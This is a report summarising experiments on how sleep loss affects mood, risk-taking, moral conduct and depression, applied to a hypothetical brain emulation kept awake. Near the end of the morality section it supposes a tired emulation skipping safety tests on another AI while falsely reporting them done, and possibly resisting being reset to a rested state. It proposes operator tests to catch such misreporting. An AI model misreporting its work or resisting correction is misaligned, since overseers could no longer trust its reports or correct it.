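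Positive mood also drops early. The studies covered 18 to 110 hours awake, and the loss was not significantly larger in people who had been awake longer. An emulation kept awake for more than 18 subjective hours would probably have lost much of its enthusiasm, if the loss comes from the brain processes it reproduces and not from a tired body or a dull laboratory. Loss of positive mood is the safest emotional effect of sleep loss to predict. It would not necessarily make the emulation's work worse, but an emulation that enjoys its work less may also put less effort into it.

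The effects over weeks are less clear. Most of the sleep-restriction experiments lasted only a night or two, and Palmer and colleagues had too few longer ones to pool. Reaction times keep getting worse over two weeks of short nights, but these data don't show whether mood does too.

### Weaker reactions and less control

The bottom row of the table does not fit the amygdala account well. If sleep loss removes a brake on emotion, people should react more intensely to emotional pictures and events, yet they report reacting less. Only two studies measured this after total sleep deprivation, but the results for shortened and interrupted sleep are in the same direction. *The new science of sleep*, a review from the same year, describes emotions as feeling more intense after sleep loss, with only their outward expression reduced, so the question remains unsettled.

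Palmer and colleagues suggest that after sleep loss, the brain's emotional regions may respond more while the person feels and shows less emotion. They also offer a simpler possibility, that people are too tired to react strongly. In either case, an emulation's calm voice or flat prose would be weak evidence that it was coping well.

Very few experiments measure control over emotion directly. Tomaso and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of sleep deprivation and restriction on mood*, pooled those they found. Shortened sleep made people somewhat worse at using helpful strategies for managing their feelings (an effect of −0.32) and did not significantly increase their use of harmful ones. The studies of helpful strategies tested only children and adolescents, whose prefrontal cortex is still maturing, so the figure may not apply to an adult volunteer.

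### Anxiety and slow-wave sleep

The rise in anxiety is nearly as well established as the loss of positive mood. It appears after both sleepless nights and nights of shortened sleep, and in the sleep-deprivation experiments it peaked at around 30 hours awake. Depressive symptoms varied so much after a sleepless night that the average effect was not significant, possibly because a night awake lifts the mood of some people with depressive symptoms.

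Palmer and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Ben Simon and co-workers that directly linked reduced activity in the medial prefrontal cortex to changes in anxiety after sleep loss. Slow-wave sleep may normally protect against this. *Impaired slow-wave sleep accounts for brain aging-related increases in anxiety* (2026) describes a study of 61 older adults, about 75 years old on average. The researchers recorded their sleep overnight with scalp electrodes, measured their anxiety before and after, then scanned for shrinkage in brain regions involved in anxiety. Poorer slow-wave sleep statistically accounted for the link between brain ageing and anxiety. But the researchers didn't manipulate the participants' sleep, so something else about an ageing brain could have both impaired slow-wave sleep and increased anxiety.

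An emulation kept awake for a subjective night would probably become more anxious, but this is less certain than the loss of positive mood. Many anxiety questionnaires include physical symptoms such as a racing heart, and *Sleep and psychiatric disorders* lists stress hormones and inflammation among the pathways connecting poor sleep with mental illness. An emulation with no simulated body would lack some of these symptoms and pathways, so it might stay calmer than its original if the anxiety depends on them. Leaving out the body would not help if the prefrontal cortex is responsible.

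### REM sleep and emotional memories

Most people find that a humiliating or frightening experience hurts less with time. In 2009 Matthew Walker, one of Yoo's co-workers, and Els van der Helm proposed that REM sleep is partly responsible. During REM sleep the brain reactivates recent emotional memories while its level of noradrenaline, a chemical involved in stress and arousal, is very low. Replaying a memory in this state would preserve what happened but weaken the feeling attached to it, so without REM sleep the feeling would stay as strong.

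Some results link these emotional effects to the loss of REM sleep. In the 2015 experiment by Ben Simon and co-workers, the people who overreacted most had less REM sleep in their sleep records. Palmer and colleagues compared studies that mainly removed REM sleep with studies that mainly removed slow-wave sleep. Losing REM sleep made people's reactions more unpleasant (effect size 0.35), while losing slow-wave sleep had no significant effect (0.09).

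The difference between those two figures only just reached statistical significance, and it came from a few studies with conflicting results. In some, researchers woke people whenever they entered a particular sleep stage, while in others they cut off the first or second half of the night, which removes a mixture of stages. Losing REM sleep was also no worse for positive or negative mood than losing slow-wave sleep. The Stockholm participants lost most of their REM sleep, and the 16 young people who rated the pictures both times found them, if anything, slightly less unpleasant afterwards.

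These experiments mostly test how people react in general after losing REM sleep, whereas the hypothesis concerns particular memories. *Emotion, emotion regulation and sleep* notes that people who have missed sleep get extra REM and slow-wave sleep on the following nights. This suggests that the brain needs some of both, but it doesn't show what the brain uses either for. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would need to show people something upsetting, allow or prevent REM sleep, and then measure how much the same thing upsets them the next day compared with something new. However, preventing REM sleep usually means waking people repeatedly, which is unpleasant in itself.

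If the hypothesis is correct, an emulation that never sleeps would accumulate memories of bad experiences without their emotional force fading. After a subjective month, it might still feel its first argument with a colleague as sharply as on the day it happened. An operator could test the hypothesis more cleanly than any sleep laboratory by starting two copies from the same saved state, giving both the same upsetting experience, and suppressing REM sleep in only one, without waking it.

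## How does sleep loss change risk-taking and the value placed on rewards?

Sleep-deprived people often decide badly when outcomes are uncertain, but it is much less clear that they want more risk. Experiments on willingness to gamble mostly find little change after one night awake. Sleep loss more clearly harms decisions in experiments where people have to learn from results as they go.

### Four meanings of "riskier"

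Someone whose choices look riskier after a bad night may have changed in any of four ways.

- Uncertain gains appeal to them more, so they give up a sure $4 for a gamble they would have refused the day before.
- Losses bother them less.
- They discount the future more steeply, taking a small reward now over a larger one later.
- They fail to learn from results, and go on making a choice that has stopped paying.

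A coin toss illustrates how the weights on gains and losses affect a choice. Suppose heads wins $24 and tails loses $14. A player gains $5 a toss on average, yet many people would refuse, because people typically weigh a possible loss about twice as heavily as a gain of the same size. If g is the weight on the gain and λ the weight on the loss, the toss is worth

V = (0.5 × g × 24) − (0.5 × λ × 14)

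and the player accepts when V is above zero.

| Player | g | λ | V | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1 | 2 | 12 − 14 = −2 | Refuse |
| Cares less about losses | 1 | 1.5 | 12 − 10.5 = +1.5 | Accept |
| Drawn more to gains | 1.25 | 2 | 15 − 14 = +1 | Accept |

The player accepts whenever λ divided by g is below 24/14, or about 1.71. The choice alone doesn't show which weight has changed, which is one reason researchers have used brain scans.

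### Gains and losses after one night awake

In *Sleep deprivation elevates expectation of gains and attenuates response to losses* (2007), Vinod Venkatraman and his colleagues scanned 26 young adults who gambled after 24 hours awake. When they made riskier choices, the right nucleus accumbens, a region that responds to the prospect of reward, was more active than after normal sleep. The insula and the orbitofrontal cortex, two regions involved in emotional reactions to outcomes, responded less to losses. The insula's response was also weaker in 13 people who only watched a computer choose. These scans would fit both changes in the table, but the participants' choices stayed the same.

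In *Sleep Deprivation Biases the Neural Mechanisms Underlying Economic Preferences* (2011), Venkatraman, Huettel and colleagues had volunteers adjust gambles with five possible outcomes, some gains and some losses. After a night awake, the volunteers moved from protecting themselves against losses to increasing the possible gains. Duke Health reports that the study tested 29 people, at 8 a.m. when rested and at 6 a.m. after the sleepless night, so the circadian clock may have contributed to the difference.

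Venkatraman and his co-workers directly measured how heavily people weigh losses and found no change, although the shift looks like a lower weight on losses. Mullette-Gillman, Kurnianingsih and Liu (2015), in *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences*, also found no change, using tasks designed to measure attitudes to uncertainty and to losses separately. Before choosing a gamble over a sure amount, their participants wanted its average payout to be 48% higher than that amount when they were rested and 52% higher after a night awake. To choose a coin toss over a sure $4, they needed it to pay $11.84 when rested and $12.16 after a night awake.

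The average weight on losses in 17 people rose from 1.98 to 2.16, whereas carelessness about losses would lower it. A rough 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.18 to a rise of 0.54. A typical player's weight would need to fall by nearly 0.3 for them to accept the coin toss in the table. An average fall that large therefore looks unlikely after one night, though some individuals may change that much.

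Sleep loss did change how people chose between possible gains. They relied a little less on expected value (the payout multiplied by its probability) and a little more on the odds of winning. Someone who goes by odds alone will give up a sure $4 for a 75% chance of $5.30 but not for a 25% chance of $40. They accept a gamble worth about $4 on average and refuse one worth $10. This habit can look reckless or timid depending on which gambles the experimenter offers. Mullette-Gillman and colleagues suggest that it could explain the 2011 result.

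McKenna and colleagues (2007) tested both known risks and ambiguous ones, where people aren't told the odds. According to Mullette-Gillman's summary, sleep loss made people less averse to risk when they stood to gain, but also less willing to take it when they stood to lose. Rested people usually avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses, so both changes moved people towards the middle. More random choosing might explain this, since it would have the same effect even if people's preferences stayed the same.

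The brain evidence has also become less consistent. Neuroscience News' *Sleep Loss Impairs Decision-Making* covers a study of 56 adults in which a night without sleep dulled responses to both wins and losses. This contradicts the simple account that sleep loss heightens the brain's response to gains and dulls its response to losses.

### Learning from results

In the Iowa Gambling Task, people draw cards from four decks without knowing what is in them. According to *Post Learning Sleep Improves Cognitive-Emotional Decision-Making*, two decks pay $100 a card, but their penalties leave the player $250 down after ten cards. The other two pay $50 a card and leave the player $250 up. One of the $100 decks is especially tempting because nine cards in ten carry no penalty, so the tenth must cost $1,250.

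Killgore and colleagues (2006) found that people chose worse on this task after 49 hours awake than when rested. Because the bad decks offer the bigger wins, these choices could equally reflect a taste for risk or trouble connecting a deck with its results. *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* favours the second explanation, noting that people with amnesia also struggle to use the outcomes of earlier choices.

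*Feedback Blunting* (2015), by Paul Whitney and colleagues, separates learning from gambling more clearly. Thirteen people stayed awake for 62 hours while 13 others slept normally. Everyone had to learn, from feedback alone, which stimuli to respond to and which to let pass. Partway through, the rule reversed without warning.

The sleepless group struggled to learn the original rule and did far worse after the reversal. Lapses of attention could not explain this, and their working-memory test scores had not changed significantly. Their skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with emotional arousal, responded less to feedback. Whitney and his co-workers call this feedback blunting. A sleep-deprived person may notice an error, but it may have little effect on their next choice.

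Hiding some of the stimuli or feedback from well-rested people didn't reproduce the pattern seen after sleep loss, which suggests that the pattern doesn't arise simply because tired people miss information. In WSU's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, Whitney says that sleep loss seemed to do little harm to decisions in laboratory studies but can cause serious trouble in real life. In many laboratory tasks, people are told the odds and the odds never change, so there is nothing to learn.

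Whitney's experiment was small and the deprivation severe, so an ordinary night of lost sleep may do much less. However, *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* reports that people used negative feedback less well after only 8 hours of deprivation, well before alertness consistently drops at 15 to 20 hours. That is surprisingly early, and other laboratories should replicate the result before anyone relies on it.

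Short nights may have a more selective effect. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* describes "reward-chasing", in which people still respond to rewards but put less effort into combining feedback across several trials. A person in this state could look motivated but miss a gradual change for the worse.

### Patience and effort

Researchers measure patience with delay discounting, the rate at which a reward loses value as its date moves further away. In the usual formula, an amount A that arrives after D days is worth A / (1 + kD) today. (This k is a discount rate, unrelated to an emulation's speed-up factor.)

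*The effects of sleep restriction and time of day on food-specific impulsivity* (Kakoschke, Dickinson and Drummond, 2025) reports the largest experiment described here, with hypotheses and methods filed in advance. For one week, 118 young adults tried to sleep 5 to 6 hours a night, and for another week 8 to 9 hours. Their average discount rate was 0.017 after the short nights and 0.016 after the long ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. At those rates, $55 due in 30 days is worth about $36.40 now after short nights and $37.20 after long ones. Participants slept at home and could drink coffee, which may have protected them somewhat, though they still had more lapses of attention after the short nights.

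In a second experiment, Kakoschke and colleagues tested 119 people at 3–5 in the afternoon and 3–5 in the morning. Participants discounted medium-sized sums more steeply at night, but not small sums, large sums or all sums together. Even that result depended on a one-tailed test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction, so it is weak evidence that people are less patient at night. The paper's abstract leaves out these qualifications.

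One sleepless night doesn't seem to make people impatient either. In *Sleep Deprivation Alters Effort Discounting but not Delay Discounting of Monetary Rewards*, Libedinsky, Massar and colleagues (2013) found no effect in three experiments, although they had thought there might be one, partly because sleep loss alters the brain's dopamine signalling. People became more patient simply by repeating the task, so in the second experiment the researchers waited until each person's choices had settled, and in the third they tested each person only once. Some other studies do link sleep loss to steeper discounting of delayed rewards, and *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* covers only three human sleep experiments.

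Sleep loss made people less willing to work. Libedinsky and colleagues offered people $20 for typing a set number of words backwards, or a smaller sum for doing nothing. After a night awake, people accepted less money to avoid the typing. The typing was set for a later session, so they weren't just avoiding a chore while exhausted. Only 14 people completed the experiment, but the result fits the loss of positive mood after a sleepless night. A tired emulation might choose a quick check over a thorough one even if it values the result as much as it would when rested.

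### Weeks of short nights

The evidence that people seek more risk is somewhat better for chronic sleep restriction. Maric and colleagues (2017) found that risk-seeking rose over a week of restricted sleep without the participants noticing, much as people stop noticing that their reactions have slowed.

*Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* (Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2025), a scoping review that maps research without pooling the results, describes a similar contrast. In one experiment, people took more risks in a card game after several short nights, but not after one night without sleep. In another, several short nights weakened people's ability to combine different pieces of information more than one sleepless night did. These findings would make sense if risk judgement depends partly on the slower process that seems to drive the decline in vigilance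 over weeks. Nobody has tested that link directly, and the samples are small.

The review by Agyapong-Opoku and colleagues covers 25 studies published since 2014, with 2,276 participants. Sleep loss impaired decisions in 16 of them and had no significant effect in six. Nine reported more risky choices. These totals are a poor guide to the size of any effect, because large and small studies count equally and the results from gambling tasks are combined with those from simulated driving and people's ratings of their own decisions. The review also classes an experiment by Mullette-Gillman and colleagues as a null result, although the experiment found a change in strategy.

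Sleep loss may also change people's risk-taking in opposite directions, which an average would hide. Ferrara, Bottasso and colleagues (2015), in *Gender Differences in Sleep Deprivation Effects on Risk and Inequality Aversion*, tested 32 students with and without a night's sleep. According to the review, the men took more risks when sleep-deprived and the women took fewer. With about 16 of each sex, chance could have produced much of the difference.

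### Repeated high-stakes decisions

Feedback blunting is the greatest risk for an emulation that makes the same kind of decision many times and can see the results. Giving moderately less weight to losses could even help it, because the coin toss in the table is a good bet for anyone who can play it often. Over 100 tosses, the player earns $500 on average and would very rarely finish behind. Feedback blunting has no such benefit. If a policy that earned $25 per decision starts to lose $25, an emulation that notices after five decisions loses $125, and one that notices after 40 loses $1,000.

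High speed could make this worse. At a thousand times normal speed, a result that takes an hour to come back from the outside world arrives about 42 subjective days after the decision. By then the emulation may have based hundreds of other choices on the same mistake. It would get very little feedback for the number of decisions it makes, so it would need to take all of that feedback into account.

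The ranking changes if one bad outcome would end everything. An emulation deciding whether to release a dangerous system may never get to use what it learns from a mistake, so the weight it gives to losses matters most. The evidence that one lost night lowers this weight is poor, and the evidence on weeks of short nights is only suggestive. But the possible harm is large, and it would be easy to leave irreversible decisions to a copy started from a rested saved state.

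All this assumes that the emulation reproduces the brain processes that give feedback its effect. An emulation without a body would respond normally if sweating is merely a by-product of the brain's reaction. But if bodily arousal helps people learn from errors, such an emulation might respond weakly to feedback even when fully rested, and comparing its tired and rested copies would not reveal the problem. The operator would need to give the volunteer a reversal task before the scan and compare the emulation's results with the volunteer's.

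## Does sleep loss make people less moral, honest or helpful?

After a night or two without sleep, people give much the same answers about right and wrong as before, but their conduct is less reliable. In one experiment, people cheated more for money after a week of short nights, and in others they gave less away or said they would help less. Many of these studies record only what people say they would do, and those that record actual behaviour have had mixed results.

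### Moral judgement

Most experiments on moral judgement use imaginary dilemmas. In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless somebody pulls a lever to divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large man into the trolley's path. Most people approve of pulling the lever but not of pushing the man, although the numbers are the same. *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices* (Cellini, Lotto and colleagues, 2017) describes a common explanation, which is that the thought of pushing someone causes an immediate aversion strong enough to outweigh the benefit of saving more lives. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, accept the push unusually often. Since sleep loss reduces prefrontal activity, sleepless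 people might accept it more often too.

There is little sign that sleep loss makes people less moral, honest or helpful. In *The effects of 53 hours of sleep deprivation on moral judgment* (2007), William Killgore and his colleagues gave 26 adults moral dilemmas when rested and again after 53 hours awake. Sleep loss slowed their answers to emotional dilemmas like the footbridge problem, but not to less emotional ones. It also changed some participants' willingness to accept solutions that violated their own moral beliefs, mainly among those who scored low on a test of emotional intelligence. Killgore told the American Academy of Sleep Medicine that the findings did not suggest a decline in "morality".

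One night awake has even less effect. In *The impact of one night of sleep deprivation on moral judgments*, Tempesta, Couyoumdjian and colleagues (2012) tested 48 students and found no change in what they judged acceptable. The sleepless students answered the less emotional dilemmas slightly faster, a difference of borderline statistical significance. In both experiments, sleep loss made answers to emotional dilemmas slower relative to answers to unemotional ones, so it may make it harder to weigh feelings against consequences even when the judgment stays the same.

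Cellini and colleagues tested the effect of extra sleep. They gave 60 people moral dilemmas at 9 in the morning and 5 in the afternoon, and 40 of them napped in between. Napping had no detectable effect on their choices, whether or not it included REM sleep. But nobody in the study was short of sleep, so it is a weak test of what sleep loss does.

### Principles and rules

Two people can reach the same moral verdict for different reasons, and the Defining Issues Test measures those reasons. It presents five dilemmas, each with twelve considerations that a person rates and ranks by importance. The scores show how much weight the person gives to general principles of justice, to rules and social order, and to personal interest.

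Olsen, Pallesen and Eid (2010), in *The Impact of Partial Sleep Deprivation on Moral Reasoning in Military Officers*, measured how much 71 Norwegian officer cadets relied on principles, rules and self-interest in their moral reasoning, once when rested and once after five days with about 2.5 hours of sleep a night. When tired, the cadets relied much less on principles and more on rules. Their self-interested reasoning did not change overall.

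The moral reasoning of the 24 cadets who reasoned best when rested declined the most, and they also became more self-interested. The 23 weakest reasoners didn't change. Roughly this pattern could appear even if sleep loss lowered everyone's score by the same amount, because Olsen and colleagues sorted the cadets by their rested scores. People picked for a high score on one test tend to score lower on the next, partly because luck helped them the first time, and low scorers tend to rise. The top group would therefore appear to fall steeply and the bottom group to stay where it was. If good reasoners really are more vulnerable to sleep loss, that would be alarming for an emulation, because a project would presumably choose someone who reasons well.

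A later Norwegian experiment found a smaller change after much milder sleep loss. In *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work*, Sunde, Harris and colleagues (2024) had 30 young adults work three night shifts in a row on two occasions, and gave them the test at 3:30 on the second night. Principled reasoning scores averaged 51 by day and 46 at night. Rule-based reasoning rose from 23 to 27, and self-interested reasoning barely changed, from 18 to 19.

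The drop at night was significant under warm white light but not under bluer light, which keeps people more alert. The two lighting conditions did not differ significantly from each other, so this is only weak evidence that reduced alertness caused the drop. Participants always took the daytime test last, after two earlier tests, so practice may have raised their daytime scores. The circadian clock may also explain part of the drop.

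An emulation that falls back on good rules when tired could be safer than one that trusts its own reasoning, provided that the rules cover the case and the emulation notices the moral problem. In *The impact of partial sleep deprivation on military naval officers' ability*, Olsen, Pallesen and Espevik tested the ability to notice moral problems in a simulated naval operation. Sunde and colleagues cite the result as evidence that partial sleep loss makes people worse at anticipating such problems.

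### Honesty

Early work linked short sleep to dishonesty mostly by correlation. *Lack of sleep and unethical conduct* (Barnes, Schaubroeck and colleagues, 2011) found in laboratory studies that people who slept less behaved less ethically. In a survey across various workplaces, supervisors reported more unethical behaviour from employees who slept little or badly. *Sleep Deprivation Linked To Inappropriate, Unethical Behavior on the Job*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that nurses who had slept less than six hours were more likely to admit, at the end of a twelve-hour shift, to making hurtful comments or deliberately working slowly. A stressful job or a troubled home could cause both bad sleep and bad behaviour.

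*Unethical decision making and sleep restriction* (Dickinson and Masclet, 2023) avoids that problem by randomly assigning people to a week of restricted sleep (5 to 6 hours a night) or a week of good sleep. The participants then had two chances to cheat for money. In a coin-flip task, they could lie with little risk, because the researchers could detect lying only from an improbable number of lucky results across the group. In a task built around number puzzles, the researchers could identify individual cheats. The sleep-restricted group cheated significantly more in both tasks.

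The same participants could also "burn" other people's money, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how they did this. In an earlier version of the paper, Dickinson and Masclet (2021) suggest that the effect of sleepiness depends on the victim. Cheating took money from the researchers' budget, a fairly abstract victim, whereas burning hurt another participant. On their account, sleepy people deliberate less, and this weakens honesty more when the person harmed is remote.

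That explanation came after the result and needs its own test. The tasks also differ in that people gain money by cheating but not by burning another person's money. Still, this is the best evidence here that sleep loss affects moral behaviour, because it combines random assignment with real acts and real money. But it is thin, and Agyapong-Opoku and colleagues found few studies of ethical decisions under sleep loss.

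People's answers about their own honesty may be a poor substitute for observing their behavior. Cellini and colleagues also asked their participants whether they would lie, steal or break other everyday rules for personal advantage in hypothetical situations. The participants chose the violation about 38% of the time in the morning and 48% in the afternoon, whether or not they had napped. Sleepiness can't explain the rise, because they were less sleepy in the afternoon.

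### Helping

*Sleep loss leads to the withdrawal of human helping across individuals, groups* (Ben Simon, Vallat and colleagues, 2022) reports three studies, two of which measure what people say they would do.

In the first study, 24 young adults completed a questionnaire after a normal night and after a night awake, in random order. It asked, for example, whether they would help a stranger carry her grocery bags or give a colleague a lift home. On a scale from 1 to 5, willingness to help averaged 3.88 when people were rested and 3.59 when they were sleep-deprived. The 95% interval for the drop runs from 0.07 to 0.51, so the effect could be trivial or fairly large. The drop was similar for strangers and for people they knew.

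Brain scans from the same mornings showed less activity in regions that people use to think about other minds. Participants whose activity in these regions fell further also tended to lose more of their willingness to help, but the correlation (0.42 in 23 people) was barely statistically significant. During the scan they rated how warm and competent various people seemed, and these ratings hardly changed after the night awake.

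The second study followed 136 people for four days through online sleep diaries and a shorter questionnaire. They were less willing to help after nights with lower sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed that a person spends asleep. The effect was tiny, since efficiency typically varied by about two percentage points from a person's own average, which corresponds to roughly 0.04 points on the helping scale. Hours of sleep made no significant difference, which counts against the claim that losing sleep makes people less helpful.

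The third study measured actual behaviour, using the hour that most American states skip each spring when they move their clocks forward, which makes people lose up to an hour of sleep. Ben Simon and colleagues analysed more than three million gifts to school projects on the website DonorsChoose from 2001 to 2016. Average donations were about 10% lower in the week after the change than in the surrounding weeks. Arizona and Hawaii, which don't change their clocks, provide a comparison, as does the autumn change, which doesn't shorten anyone's sleep. The table converts the paper's estimates into percentages and adds approximate 95% intervals.

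| Week examined | Change in average donation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spring change, states that change their clocks | −10% | −17% to −3% |
| Same week, Arizona and Hawaii | +2% | −13% to +19% |
| Autumn change, states that change their clocks | −3% | −10% to +5% |

The comparisons are weaker than they first appear. The interval for Arizona and Hawaii includes a 10% fall, so donations there may have dropped just as much. Neither comparison differs significantly from the spring result. The data also cover only 16 spring changes, however many people gave money. Something else that tends to happen at that time of year, such as a fundraising campaign, could lower the average gift.

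### The sentencing claim

Another study of the clock change shows how easily such a result can prove unreliable. In 2017 Kyoungmin Cho, Christopher Barnes and Cristiano Guanara reported that American federal judges gave sentences about 5% longer on the Monday after the spring change. The result attracted attention because it suggested that an hour of lost sleep could add months to a defendant's prison sentence.

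The following year, the legal scholar Holger Spamann published a comment reanalysing the data. He found that the result was statistically significant only because of how Cho and her co-authors had transformed the sentence lengths and which cases they had left out. With better methods, the effect was not significant in the same years, 1992 to 2003. From 2004 to 2016, sentences were slightly shorter on average on those Mondays.

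Spamann's criticism doesn't refute the donation study, which uses different data and includes more comparisons. But researchers using such records make many choices about outliers, weeks and transformations, and a modest effect may depend on those choices. Ben Simon and colleagues also took logarithms and removed extreme donations. Both steps are reasonable, but the 10% figure still needs to be confirmed with data from another charity or later years.

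### Cooperation for real money

The donation result should also be weighed against a laboratory experiment in which short sleep did not reduce giving. In *The effect of sleep on public good contributions and punishment*, Clark and Dickinson (2020) randomly assigned students to spend either 5 to 6 or 8 to 9 hours in bed a night for a week. Wrist monitors showed that the two groups slept about 5.5 and 7.2 hours a night. The students then played a public-goods game in groups of three, with 15 tokens each per round. Players earned 8 cents for each token they kept, while each token put into the common pot paid 5 cents to each of the three players. Contributing a token therefore cost the giver 3 cents and gave the other two players 10 cents between them.

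Among students who had kept to their sleep schedule, the short sleepers contributed 6.5 tokens a round and the well-rested 5.8, but the difference was not significant. When players could pay to punish one another, the short sleepers contributed 7.6 tokens and the well-rested 5.7. Clark and Dickinson take this as evidence that sleep-restricted people respond more to the threat of punishment, though the finding did not hold for every measure of sleep loss. Short sleepers punished others no more than the well-rested did.

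The experiment could have missed a small effect, since it was designed to detect differences of about half the usual spread between people. Seventeen students dropped out of the short-sleep group during the week, compared with one from the other group. If the least cooperative students quit, the remaining short sleepers would be more cooperative than the original group, although a statistical correction for dropouts made little difference to the results.

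Clark and Dickinson also describe earlier work by Dickinson and McElroy in which a week of restricted sleep did reduce trust, trustworthiness and simple gifts of money in two-person games. This may be compatible with the public-goods results. The public-goods players met the same two partners for ten rounds at a time, so contributing could pay off later by encouraging the others to contribute, whereas a gift to a stranger brings nothing back. Tired people might keep cooperating when it benefits them and become less generous when it doesn't, but nobody has yet tested that directly.

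There is also weak evidence that generosity is connected with deep sleep. *Human Prosocial Preferences Are Related to Slow-Wave Activity in Sleep* (Studler, Gianotti and colleagues, 2024) found that people with relatively strong slow waves over the right temporoparietal junction, a region involved in understanding others, gave more than they expected others to give. The 54 participants played the game before the researchers recorded their sleep, so the recorded sleep can't have caused their generosity. The slow waves and the generosity probably both reflect stable differences between people.

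### Do values change?

People who lose sleep seem to keep largely the same values but get worse at noticing moral problems, resisting temptation and making an effort for others. The evidence fits this better than a shift towards selfishness or malice. On average, neither the cadets nor the night workers gave selfish reasons more weight, as they should have if their values had become more selfish. Sleep-restricted people also didn't destroy more of other people's money or punish them more, which we would expect if they had become malicious.

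According to the Eller College of Management (2014), caffeine can help sleep-deprived people resist pressure from powerful people to behave unethically. It presumably does so by making them more alert, not by improving their principles. *Overcoming the effects of sleep deprivation on unethical behavior* argues that motivation and effort matter as well as the capacity for self-control. If that's right, a tired person may still behave well given a strong enough reason.

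The helping questionnaire is the main evidence on the other side. Ben Simon and colleagues found that willingness to help still fell after they adjusted for changes in mood and effort. They measured effort by how long people would keep pressing a key for a dollar a minute, which dropped from 5.8 minutes to 4.0 after the night awake. But key-pressing may be a poor guide to the effort of helping a stranger. An adjustment based on 23 people also can't rule out tiredness as the explanation, though a real loss of concern for others remains possible.

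The cause of an emulation's dishonesty hardly matters to anyone harmed by it. Suppose an emulation checking the safety of another AI system skips the last tests because it is tired, then reports that it ran them all. The report is false whether or not the emulation still believes in honesty.

What the operator can do depends heavily on whether sleep loss has changed the emulation's values. If it hasn't, an emulation chosen for its character would probably regret the false report once it had slept, and would support rules that make it rest. If it has, the emulation might see nothing wrong and resist being returned to a rested state. The human evidence makes intact values more likely after a week or less of poor sleep, but it doesn't show what would happen over subjective years, when repeated small acts of dishonesty might become habits that sleep doesn't undo.

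Intact values also make the problem harder to detect. A tired emulation asked about its principles would probably give the right answers, just as Tempesta's sleepless students gave the same verdicts as rested ones. A better test would give the emulation routine chances to misreport its own work when the operator already knows the truth, and compare how often it misreports late in a long waking period with how often it does so after sleep.

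The operator should pay particular attention to reports that go to people outside. If Dickinson and Masclet are right about remote victims, and the emulation reproduces the processes behind the effect, high speed could add to the risk, because people outside would reply so slowly in subjective time that they could easily seem as abstract as a research budget.

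## Why can a night without sleep relieve depression or trigger mania?

A sleepless night leaves most healthy people flat and joyless, but about half of people with depression seem to improve after one, often within hours. The depression usually returns when they next sleep. Losing sleep can also trigger mania in some people, mainly those with bipolar disorder, which causes episodes of both depression and mania. Mania is a state of abnormally high mood and energy in which people sleep little and often act recklessly. Hypomania is a milder form that can look like an unusually good week.

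### Staying awake as a treatment

*A continuum hypothesis of psychotomimetic rapid antidepressants* traces the use of sleep deprivation to treat depression to the German psychiatrist Johann Christian August Heinroth, who reported it in 1818. Interest revived in the 1960s with the case of a teacher whose depression eased after sleepless nights, and the first trial followed in 1971.

Doctors call this treatment therapeutic sleep deprivation or wake therapy. Patients, most of them in hospital with severe depression, typically stay awake for a night and the following day, about 36 hours. In the partial version, they sleep for the first half of the night and stay up for the second. *Changes in brain arousal (EEG-vigilance) after therapeutic sleep deprivation* describes this version as similarly effective and easier to tolerate. Some hospitals repeat the treatment two or three times in a week,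 and many combine it with medication.

Wu and Bunney reviewed 61 papers covering more than 1,700 people in *The biological basis of an antidepressant response to sleep deprivation and relapse* (1990). Over half of the depressed patients improved after a night without sleep. Among those who improved without medication, 83% relapsed after one night of sleep, and even a short nap could bring on a severe relapse. At those rates, if 100 unmedicated patients stayed up all night, about 50 would improve and eight or nine would still be better after their next night's sleep.

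*Self-help interventions for depressive disorders and depressive symptoms* reports that some patients recover completely after sleep deprivation, a minority get worse, and a few improve only after they have slept again. *Drs. Riemann and Berger Reply* states that sleep deprivation alone very rarely leads to full remission.

### How much of the improvement is real?

The response rate most people quote comes from *Meta-Analysis of the Antidepressant Effects of Acute Sleep Deprivation* (Boland and colleagues, 2017), which combined 66 studies. It found that 45% of patients responded in studies with a randomised control group and 50% in studies without one. Both figures cover only the patients who lost sleep, so neither shows how many would have improved anyway.

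Stewart (2018), in *Does a Meta-Analysis of Sleep Deprivation Studies Demonstrate Efficacy?*, re-examined five of the randomised trials. In these, 46 of 91 patients (51%) responded to an antidepressant plus wake therapy, compared with 37 of 85 (44%) on an antidepressant alone. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 8 percentage points in favour of the antidepressant alone to 22 in favour of the combination.

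Boland and Gehrman (2018), in *Drs Boland and Gehrman Reply*, accepted the figures but pointed out that these trials measured the effect of medication after several weeks. Wake therapy works overnight, and they knew of no placebo that produces a 50% response by the next day. They conceded that placebo effects may contribute. Patients know whether they have slept, and depression scores depend heavily on what patients report. Patients who stay up for treatment hope to feel better, whereas healthy volunteers expect to feel awful, so expectations could explain part of the difference between the two groups.

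A larger review, *Sleep deprivation as a treatment for major depressive episodes* (Mitter, De Crescenzo and colleagues, 2022), reached a more negative conclusion. It found 29 randomised trials with 1,246 participants and could pool 18 of the trials. Its strict analysis compared patients whose treatment differed only in whether it included sleep deprivation. A looser analysis also included trials that tested sleep deprivation as part of a package, sometimes with light therapy or changed sleep times. The table gives standardised differences in depressive symptoms, where negative numbers mean milder symptoms in the patients who lost sleep.

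| Time of measurement | Strict comparison, 95% interval | Packages included, estimate and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | no estimate | −0.10 (−0.46 to 0.26) |
| 72 hours | no estimate | −0.55 (−1.15 to 0.06) |
| 1 week | −0.37 to 0.61 | −0.46 (−0.70 to −0.21) |
| 2 weeks | −0.32 to 0.63 | −0.35 (−0.90 to 0.20) |
| 4 weeks | −0.08 to 0.68 | −0.28 (−0.87 to 0.31) |
| 3 months | −0.68 to 1.12 | −0.55 (−1.01 to −0.09) |

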